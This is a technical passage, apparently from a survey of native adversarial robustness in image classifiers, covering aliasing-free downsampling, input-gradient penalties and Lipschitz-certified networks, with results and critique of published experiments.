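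This could help an attacker. In two dimensions, the alternating row becomes a checkerboard, and a budget of 1/255 allows one far too faint for people to notice. If a network sampled it directly, the next layer would receive a uniform change in brightness. Even a network that had learned to rely on coarse patterns would therefore still be exposed to the fine checkerboard.

### Where ordinary networks break the rule

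A strided convolution gives the same result as running an ordinary convolution and then discarding every second row and column. This is safe only if the filter has removed the frequencies above the new limit, and training on clean images doesn't require it to. A filter that copies the pixel beneath it passes the alternating row unchanged. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a feature map past a group of convolutions and must shrink it too. They usually do this with a 1×1 filter, which covers a single pixel and so cannot smooth anything.

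Max pooling has a similar problem. Applied to the pairs in 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, it gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, every pair contains a 1 and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Average pooling is better because it reduces the row that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero, but it still lets through 38% of the wave with three cycles in eight pixels.

### Blurring before sampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to smooth a signal before sampling it. Richard Zhang brought this to modern convolutional networks in 2019 with blur pooling, which applies a fixed smoothing filter before the network drops values. In 2020, Zou and colleagues used filters that the network learns instead. Both mainly wanted to make networks less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

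Blurring with a filter of weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, for example, removes the alternating row and cuts the three-cycle wave to 15% of its strength. It also weakens the one-cycle wave to 85%, although the smaller grid could have represented that wave accurately.

*Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) explains why a wider blur would not solve the problem. These methods approximate a Gaussian filter, whose frequency response is also Gaussian. The response falls towards zero but never reaches it, so some of the unwanted detail always remains. The ideal filter keeps all frequencies below the limit and removes all those above it, but a convolution would need an infinitely wide kernel to do this. The published methods use filters of at most about 7×7.

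### Cutting the spectrum

The ideal filter is easy to apply to the frequencies themselves. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, replace each downsampling step with a Fourier transform, a crop and an inverse transform. If F is the spectrum of a K×L feature map, arranged with the lowest frequencies in the centre, the method keeps

$$F_{\text{low}} = F\big[\tfrac{K}{4}:\tfrac{3K}{4},\; \tfrac{L}{4}:\tfrac{3L}{4}\big].$$

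For a 32×32 map, this is the central 16×16 block, a quarter of the 1,024 coefficients. The inverse transform turns the block into a 16×16 map. The three-cycle wave disappears completely and the one-cycle wave keeps its full strength. The operation has no weights to learn or settings to tune.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) had already proposed a method of downsampling through the Fourier transform and proved it optimal for reconstructing the original signal. The method improved accuracy and robustness to shifts on CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet.

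After clean training, FrequencyLowCut pooling also has its clearest effect on robustness to shifts. Grabinski and colleagues measured how consistently a PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order, classified CIFAR-10 images after shifting them. The ordinary network was consistent 86.5% of the time, the one with Zou's adaptive blurring 91.5%, and the one with FrequencyLowCut pooling 94.5%. Zhang's fixed blur did no better than the ordinary network, perhaps because its design suited larger images. All four networks had a clean accuracy of about 95%.

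The same change did little against attacks. Accuracy rose from 7.15% to 10.00% under PGD at ε = 1/255, and from 6.68% to 11.27% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Accuracy on common corruptions went from 74.38% to 74.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. Grabinski and colleagues call these differences marginal. They had expected this, and argue that correct downsampling has to be combined with adversarial training.

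### Ripples and the Hamming window

A sharp cut in the spectrum causes ringing. An edge in an image is a sum of waves of many frequencies, and the fine waves cancel the ripples that the coarse ones would otherwise leave on either side. Removing all the fine waves at once leaves those ripples in place. Mathematically, multiplying the spectrum by a box that is 1 inside and 0 outside is the same as convolving the image with a sinc function, sin(x)/x, which swings between positive and negative values and dies away slowly.

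Suppose a long row of pixels jumps from 0 to 1. After the cut, the samples around the jump are roughly

$$0.04,\; -0.07,\; 0.75,\; 1.07,\; 0.96,\; 1.03 .$$

The flat regions now contain ripples that were not in the original row. A network downsamples several times, so the ripples can build up.

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, soften the cut. Their method, aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP), multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window before cropping it. In one dimension the window is

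$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\Big), \qquad 0 \le n \le N, \quad \alpha = \tfrac{25}{46},$$

and the two-dimensional version multiplies a horizontal window by a vertical one. The weight is 1 at the lowest frequency, in the centre of the spectrum, and falls to 0.09 at the outer ends.

If N is the full width of the spectrum, as the order of the steps implies, the weight at the cut is α, or about 0.54. The spectrum then drops to zero from 54% at the cut instead of from 100%, so the ripples shrink but do not vanish. The samples around the jump become roughly 0.01, 0.00, 0.71, 1.04, 0.98 and 1.02.

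Multiplying the spectrum by the window H is equivalent to convolving each row and column of the image with the weights 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, because a single cosine in the spectrum corresponds to a pair of neighbouring pixels in the image. ASAP therefore amounts to FrequencyLowCut pooling with a mild 3×3 blur in front of it. Because it combines the two earlier remedies, any advantage it has over the sharp cut could come from less ringing or simply from more smoothing.

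Grabinski and colleagues' implementation also corrects a numerical fault that moved the image slightly to one side after repeated Fourier transforms. It transposes the image before every other transform.

### Clean training on CIFAR-10

For *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski and colleagues trained four architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images, with five random seeds for each type of downsampling. They attacked the networks with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

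| Network | Downsampling | Clean | APGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.03 | 72.49 | 76.93 |
| ResNet-18 | FrequencyLowCut | 93.12 | 74.17 | 78.59 |
| ResNet-18 | ASAP | 93.12 | 75.06 | 78.68 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Ordinary | 94.33 | 69.36 | 77.08 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | FrequencyLowCut | 94.33 | 66.30 | 79.33 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ASAP | 94.51 | 71.24 | 79.90 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 92.91 | 68.75 | 75.67 |
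| PreAct-ResNet-18 | FrequencyLowCut | 92.91 | 65.95 | 78.34 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | ASAP | 93.19 | 67.98 | 78.91 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Ordinary | 94.72 | 75.55 | 71.33 |
| MobileNet-v2 | FrequencyLowCut | 94.30 | 77.65 | 71.43 |
| MobileNet-v2 | ASAP | 94.49 | 78.24 | 71.57 |

The paper gives no perturbation budget for these attacks, so the APGD column shows how the types of downsampling rank but not how robust the networks are. An ordinary PreAct-ResNet-18 scores 68.75% here and 7.15% under PGD at 1/255 in the 2022 paper. A smaller budget or different training could explain the gap. The 2023 networks used label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class.

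ASAP improves ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v2 by about 2.6 points under attack, well beyond the variation between seeds. Wide-ResNet-50-2's 1.9-point gain is less certain because its results varied much more. PreAct-ResNet-18 loses 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Against the one-step attack FGSM, PreAct-ResNet-18 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 did better with ordinary downsampling.

The gains on corruptions are more consistent, at 1.7 to 3.2 points for three of the networks. MobileNet-v2 gains only 0.2 points, less than the spread between its runs. FrequencyLowCut pooling alone gives most of the improvement, so the window adds little on corrupted images.

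Comparing the two papers also shows how much the result depends on training. Both tested FrequencyLowCut pooling in PreAct-ResNet-18 on the same dataset. The pooling raised accuracy under attack by 2.9 points in the 2022 paper but lowered it by 2.8 points in the 2023 paper. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.3 points in 2022 and by 2.7 points in 2023.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments have a stated budget, ε = 1/255. Each entry below gives the percentage accuracy with ordinary downsampling, then with ASAP.

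| Network | Clean | FGSM | APGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.56 → 69.53 | 21.20 → 36.44 | 0.01 → 0.31 | 34.37 → 40.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 → 77.12 | 36.00 → 57.72 | 0.07 → 0.67 | 40.80 → 50.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 → 78.11 | 38.66 → 59.56 | 0.04 → 1.32 | 46.09 → 53.13 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 → 79.68 | 37.74 → 53.43 | 0.28 → 0.61 | 45.23 → 48.99 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.36 → 66.83 | 14.29 → 25.58 | 0.00 → 0.29 | 34.13 → 35.10 |

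None of these networks withstands APGD, so the gains of 11 to 22 points under FGSM do not amount to real robustness.

ASAP improves accuracy on corrupted images by a large margin, nearly ten points for ResNet-50. Better clean accuracy explains little of this, because ResNet-50's gap between clean and corrupted accuracy also shrinks, from 35 points to 26. FrequencyLowCut pooling is again almost as good, within about half a point of ASAP on every network.

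However, the ordinary networks in this comparison are pre-trained models supplied with PyTorch, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the others themselves, only once each, following the original recipes. Any difference between the two sets of training runs would therefore appear in the table as an effect of pooling. MobileNet-v2 also lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy with either new method, so the replacement does not suit every architecture. A 2025 revision of *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* still claims greater robustness to both attacks and corruptions, at similar clean accuracy.

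### Keeping the feature maps larger

A network can also avoid some of the problem by downsampling less. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) enlarge the maps that reach the last pooling step by enlarging the input image or reducing the strides. They argue from averaging and do not mention aliasing.

Suppose noise in the image changes each entry of an H×W feature map independently, by an amount that averages zero and lies between a and b. If the last step averages the map into a single number, the probability that this number changes by at least γ is at most

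$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big).$$

With b − a = 1 and γ = 0.25, the bound is 0.27 for a 4×4 map and 0.0007 for an 8×8 map, because the individual changes cancel better when there are more of them. With max pooling, the corresponding bound gets worse as the map grows, because a larger map is more likely to contain an extreme value. Xu and colleagues saw the same contrast in a randomly initialised network given noisy input.

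An attacker does not add independent noise, though. A deliberate perturbation can push all the entries in the same direction, and then their average moves as far as they do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strict assumption and that the range b − a may grow with the map, so enlarging the maps helps only up to a point. The improvements they highlight on CIFAR-10 come from networks that also use defences such as adversarial training, so they are not evidence of native robustness. Reducing a stride also removes a sampling step, so any resulting improvement could come from better averaging, less aliasing or both.

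### Does aliasing cause fragility?

The case for a causal role began with a correlation. In her thesis, Grabinski measures aliasing by running each strided convolution twice. One run applies the stride as usual. The other keeps the full resolution, transforms the result and retains only the low frequencies that fit on the smaller grid. If the two spectra of feature map k are S_k and R_k, the aliasing measure over K maps is

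$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|R_k - S_k\|_1 .$$

For the row that alternates between 1 and −1, the strided output is a constant 1 and the alias-free output is 0, so the measure is 1. The measure is 0 if the convolution has already removed all frequencies above the new limit.

Grabinski applied the measure to public CIFAR-10 models of two architectures. In Wide-ResNet-28-10, adversarially trained networks had less aliasing than ordinary ones at every downsampling step. In PreAct-ResNet-18, they had less in the earlier stages but about the same in the last. Their training did not explicitly target aliasing, so they must have learned to reduce it while learning to resist attacks.

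The correlation comes mostly from the contrast between adversarially trained networks and one or two ordinary ones. Among the robust networks, less aliasing does not reliably mean more robustness. One PreAct-ResNet-18 with an aliasing measure of 3.99 in an early stage had 46.7% accuracy under PGD, while another with a measure of 6.30 reached 56.4%. The measure also depends on scale, since doubling every value in a feature map doubles the measure, even if the next normalisation step undoes the change. Part of the difference in the measure between robust and ordinary networks could therefore come from the size of their activations. Grabinski also notes that larger maps and more textured images raise the measure.

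Removing aliasing tests its effect on robustness better than measuring it does. FrequencyLowCut pooling removes all aliasing from each downsampling step where a network uses it. The PreAct-ResNet-18 in the 2022 paper still misclassified 90% of images under an attack of one brightness step, so aliasing cannot be the main reason that network was fragile.

Methods that remove aliasing equally well can also differ a great deal in robustness. On Wide-ResNet-50-2, ASAP beats FrequencyLowCut pooling by about five points under APGD, although neither produces aliasing. In Lukasik and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-20, the three smoothing methods, which leave some aliasing, withstood AutoAttack better than FrequencyLowCut pooling, which did worse than even the ordinary network. In both comparisons, the more robust networks also smoothed the frequencies below the limit, which suggests that smoothing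 helps against attacks more than removing aliasing does.

Networks without downsampling are fragile too. Grabinski trained a fully connected network on MNIST with about as many weights as a small convolutional one. The convolutional network was more robust at small perturbation budgets, and the fully connected one did better only above about 0.07, but neither had any robust accuracy left at ε = 0.3. Three small convolutional networks with different pooling methods also scored 0% at ε = 0.3, although the one with max pooling had more than three times the aliasing of the one with strided convolutions. A budget that large could hide smaller differences in their robustness. The fragility theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also concern fully connected networks, which do no downsampling.

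Grabinski nevertheless hypothesises that aliasing is one of the main reasons convolutional networks are vulnerable. The experiments support the weaker claim that aliasing gives fine perturbations one route into the coarse patterns a network relies on. Attackers have other routes, especially on ImageNet, where attacks already work at low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training also moves the early layers towards low frequencies, which leaves less fine detail to alias, so reduced aliasing may be largely a by-product of robustness. The evidence that aliasing reduces robustness is much stronger for image shifts, where removing it cut the share of inconsistent classifications from 13.5% to 5.5%. Aliasing may also matter in adversarial training with one-step attacks, where FrequencyLowCut pooling prevented catastrophic overfitting.

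## Can penalising input gradients replace adversarial examples?

Filter penalties and smoother downsampling rely on assumptions about which image features make a network fragile. A more direct method measures how steeply the loss rises as each training image changes, and penalises steep rises. On ImageNet, where the methods above leave networks almost defenceless against strong attacks, this penalty brings a modern network within five percentage points of adversarial training. It needs no adversarial examples, but it lowers clean accuracy and builds in an assumption about the attacker. At the strength needed on ImageNet, it has worked only with smooth activation functions.

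### The penalty and double back-propagation

To first order, the worst perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of this norm to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1\Big].$$

To lower the penalty, training must compute how the penalty changes with each weight, which means differentiating a derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced a way to do this in 1991, called double back-propagation, to help networks generalise. A first backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the image, and the software records every step of that calculation. The norm of the gradient is a number that depends on the weights, so a second backward pass can differentiate it in the usual way. *Shaping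 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that this never requires the full matrix of second derivatives.

A small loss gradient does not guarantee robustness, even in a linear model with two classes. If the model has weights w and gives the correct class probability p, the L1 norm of its loss gradient is (1 − p)‖w‖₁. With p = 0.9 and ‖w‖₁ = 100, the norm is 10. Doubling every weight changes no classifications, and an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. But p rises to 0.988 and the norm falls to 2.4, so the penalty shrinks only because the model is more confident. On misclassified images the same doubling increases the penalty, which limits how far training can lower the penalty this way.

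### The link to one-step attacks

Penalising the gradient is closely related to training on FGSM examples. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* considers training that gives equal weight to each image and its attacked version. If δ* is the one-step attack, then for small budgets

$$\tfrac12\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta^{*})\big] \;\approx\; L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

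Including the attacked images in training therefore has the same effect as a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. The paper tested this with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using attacks of 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255. Gradient penalties, training on one-step attacks and training on seven-step PGD attacks all gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. Once rescaled, L1 and L2 gradient penalties gave similar results, which suggests that training against one kind of attack also protects against the other.

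The equivalence fails if the gradient changes much between the image and its attacked version, which is more likely at larger attack budgets. Also, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so a low penalty during training does not ensure that the network is equally stable on new images.

### Early results

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised the squared L2 norm of the input gradient in small convolutional networks trained on digits, house numbers and letters. These networks withstood adversarial examples made for other networks, and withstood large perturbations better than adversarially trained networks did. The gradient-penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

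Other researchers penalised the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. Doubling a linear model's weights doubles its Jacobian, so this penalty closes the loophole described above. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) penalises the squares of these derivatives and reports significant gains against random noise and attacks. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) justifies the approach theoretically by showing that the ordinary loss plus an L1 Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under an L∞ attack.

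The measured gains varied widely. In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) applied an L1 Jacobian penalty to three small ReLU networks on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Strengthening the penalty 500-fold raised accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% in one network but only from 3.2% to 6.4% in another. They concluded that the penalty is not enough on its own.

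Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, set out to overturn the view that such penalties cannot compete with multi-step adversarial training. They considered double back-propagation too slow for large networks, so they estimated the gradient's size from the change in loss over a short step h in the gradient's direction d:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

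For L∞ attacks, they used a similar estimate of the squared L1 norm. On CIFAR-10, their best penalised network had an accuracy of 91.0% on clean images, 81.5% under attack at 2/255 and 41.3% at 8/255. Training took less than half as long as adversarial training. However, a network trained on attacks of 2/255 did better on all three measures, with 93.8%, 83.2% and 46.1%. On ImageNet, their most robust ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five predictions for 47% of images at 2/255 and 4% at 8/255. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

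### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

The strongest result so far comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them instead of relying mainly on sliding filters. Their loss was

$$0.8\,L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1, \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{4}{255},\quad \sigma = 0.225 .$$

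The network receives pixel values divided by σ, so the attacker's budget is ε/σ in the units of the network's input. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took an ordinary pretrained network and trained it for 100 more epochs with double back-propagation. They trained another copy for the same number of epochs on adversarial examples, using three PGD steps per image. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

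| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the penalised network has 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. At 1/255 the two are almost equal, though adversarial training at that smaller budget might have done better. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, with a matching cut in the ordinary loss's weight, raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

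Training with the penalty also takes less compute than adversarial training. Each batch takes the equivalent of five passes through the network with the penalty, eight with three-step adversarial training and two with ordinary training. On the same eight graphics processors, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, which is 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training and about two and a half times the 0.75 seconds for ordinary training.

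One-step adversarial training also takes little compute, but it failed in this setting. After 57 epochs, a Swin-B trained on FGSM attacks with random starting points had 52% accuracy against FGSM but only 9.78% against 100-step PGD. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. The network trained with a gradient penalty did not overfit in this way, although the two methods are equivalent for small perturbations. This is probably because FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of a large step, so a network can lower the loss there and leave it high at points along the way.

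### Why kinks in ReLU matter

Most earlier experiments used networks with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, whereas Swin uses GELU, whose slope changes gradually. To find out how much this matters, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the networks for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version to keep the comparison fair. They then trained each version for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or adversarially. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

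| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

With a smooth activation, a ResNet-50 trained with the gradient penalty comes within three points of adversarial training and has slightly higher clean accuracy. The penalty's success on ImageNet therefore does not depend on using a transformer.

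A single neuron shows how a gradient penalty can fail near the ReLU's kink. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(10x − 1) and a training image gives x = 0.09. The input to the ReLU is −0.1, so the slope with respect to x is zero and so is the penalty. If an attacker raises x to 0.11, the slope becomes 10, but the penalty was computed only at x = 0.09.

The penalty also gives no training signal for the bias, because moving the bias slightly moves the kink but leaves the slope at x = 0.09 at zero. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* derives the same result for a ReLU readout, where penalising the gradient of a score has no effect on the biases. Penalising the gradient of the loss can still affect them, but only indirectly, through the predicted probabilities.

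Replacing ReLU with a smooth function avoids both problems. Parametric Softplus, log(1 + e^{αz})/α, closely follows ReLU when α = 10, and it gives the neuron a slope of 2.7 at the training image and 7.3 at the attacked one. The penalty at the training image now partly reflects the neuron's sensitivity nearby, and changing the bias changes the slope.

Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU, however. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and became much more robust, and the small networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* matched adversarial training at a small budget. The ReLU ResNet-50 lost most of its clean accuracy, so its training broke down before it could become robust. A weaker penalty might have avoided this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that smooth networks broke down in the same way when the initial learning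 rate was too high, or without an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam.

They estimate that smoothness matters more than 20 times as much for the penalty as for adversarial training, since GELU added 23 points with the penalty and one point with adversarial training. That ratio depends on an unusually small gain in adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% at the same budget by switching from ReLU to SiLU. They trained with one PGD step instead of three and tested with PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the two gains from adversarial training are not directly comparable.

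Xie and colleagues also tested whether better gradients help without changing the network itself. They kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of Parametric Softplus only when computing gradients. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points when they used the smoother gradients only for the attack, 2.8 when they used them only for the weight updates, and 3.9 when they used them for both. Better gradients therefore help training even if the finished network still uses ReLU, which is not smooth.

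The best amount of smoothing is less clear. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial training works best when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. GELU and SiLU fall well below that range, at about 0.8 and 0.5. But smooth activations are now standard. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists GELU in several vision transformers and SiLU in EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Many current architectures would not need a new activation function to use the penalty.

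### Stability away from the training images

The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from what happens a short distance from each image. Finlay and Oberman bound the loss after a perturbation v of size at most ε by

$$L(x+v) \;\le\; L(x) + \|v\|\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_{*} + \omega(\epsilon),$$

where the starred norm is the one that matches the attack (L1 for an L∞ attack) and ω(ε) is the largest error of the linear approximation. The penalty directly reduces the middle term, but not necessarily the last one.

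Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two robust Swin networks, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other with adversarial training. On clean images, both had an average L2 gradient norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and almost the same curvature. As the researchers moved images in the direction of an attack, however, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. Adversarial training keeps the loss low at those nearby points because it trains on them. After the researchers fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty on attacked images, its robust accuracy was 56.49%, slightly above that of adversarial training alone.

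Since the method works by shrinking gradients, gradient masking is an obvious concern. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on the penalised Swin:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Attacks made on the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, compared with about 54% for PGD attacks on the penalised network itself. If its gradients had been misleading, the borrowed attacks might well have worked better.
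- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

These results make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the robustness.

Some recent methods also penalise derivatives inside the network. *DREG* (2026) argues that the gradient from image to output can look well behaved while individual layers amplify or distort the signal, and reports that penalising each layer's derivatives consistently worked better than an input-gradient penalty. Gains against attacks have been modest so far. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports an improvement of about one percentage point under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

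### Gradients that follow edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. For the ordinary Swin the correlation was −0.44, so its loss tended to be more sensitive to pixels in flat regions. For both robust networks it was +0.57.

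To test whether this pattern can itself produce robustness, they trained a network to align its gradients with edges. They made an edge map by summing the squared horizontal and vertical brightness changes at each pixel. The new penalty increased the cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of one class's score, with the class drawn at random according to the network's predictions. Cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's length, so the penalty does not directly make gradients smaller. The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

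Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. Another possible explanation is that the network learns to make the scores of all likely classes respond to a perturbation in the same way, which can satisfy the penalty because the edge map is the same whichever class the method draws. Such a perturbation would raise or lower those scores together and leave their order unchanged. The result also depends on which quantity is aligned with the edges. Aligning the loss gradient did not work at all. When the researchers used the gradient's absolute size instead, the network satisfied the penalty with gradients that followed the edges but switched rapidly between positive and negative, and it did not become robust.

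### How native is the penalty?

The penalised networks learn from clean images and their labels, so they meet the basic definition of native robustness. Finlay and Oberman's version is a borderline case because, unlike double back-propagation, it evaluates the loss on slightly shifted images. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the shift is about a twentieth of a brightness step per colour value, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

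Penalising input gradients still uses much the same information as an attack. It computes the gradient that FGSM would use and penalises a first-order estimate of the damage FGSM would do. The L1 norm comes from assuming an L∞ attacker. The attacker's budget matters less, because it only multiplies the penalty's weight and can be tuned as part of it. A penalty on high-frequency filters, by contrast, is based on an assumption about images.

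The training recipe also goes well beyond flips and crops, with RandAugment, mixup, CutMix and random erasing. Adversarial training used the same recipe, so augmentation cannot explain why the two methods' results are so close. Augmentation probably doesn't explain much of the gain over ordinary training either, since ConvNeXt-Tiny with its default augmentations scored 0% under AutoAttack at 1/255 in Lukasik and colleagues' experiments.

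On ImageNet, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, nearly as much as adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, with a PreAct-ResNet-18 at 8/255, it gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training (77.74% against 69.81%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (39.60% against 42.05%). This comparison may make the penalty look better than it is, because the baselines look weak. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 89.38%, compared with about 95% for the same architecture in Grabinski and colleagues' 2022 experiments. The adversarially trained network's 69.81% is also below the 83.7% of Finlay and Oberman's, although theirs had a different design.

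Native robustness should also extend to mild corruptions such as faint noise, because the input gradient is small, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test this. Fog or a large drop in contrast changes pixels by far more than 4/255, and the gradient at the clean image gives little information about the loss that far away.

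## Can robustness be guaranteed without adversarial examples?

An input-gradient penalty makes the loss less steep at the training images, but the loss can still rise sharply a short distance away. A Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere, because it is an upper bound on how much a network's output can change per unit change of its input. Anyone who knows this constant can prove, with one pass through the network, that no small perturbation will change a given prediction. Researchers can train networks with a known Lipschitz constant on ordinary images and labels. The best ones provably withstand small perturbations of most CIFAR-10 test images, but on ImageNet they are still much less accurate than ordinary networks.

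### From score margin to certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for image x. It is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm if, for every image and every perturbation δ,

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Suppose class y has the highest score and j is any other class. If a perturbation changes the scores by a vector Δ, the lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead can shrink by at most √2‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. If M(x) is the margin, the lead over the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

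$$R(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. This length is the certified radius.

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.5 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2 and the radius is 0.2/√2, or about 0.141, which is almost exactly 36/255, a standard test radius. A perturbation of this length can change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each.

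Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy at that radius is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its L must be at least 103. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

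### Why layer bounds can be loose

Any network of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer, including a convolution, is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. The constant of a ReLU is 1.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can greatly overstate the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore four times too small. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound exceeds a million while the true constant is still 1.

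Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the layer's spectral norm, which brings the bound down to 1. In the example it halves all the weights, so the pair now shrinks every input to a quarter of its size. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius is still four times too small. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on object detection, notes that the smaller singular values (the factors by which a layer stretches its inputs in other directions) also weaken the gradients during training.

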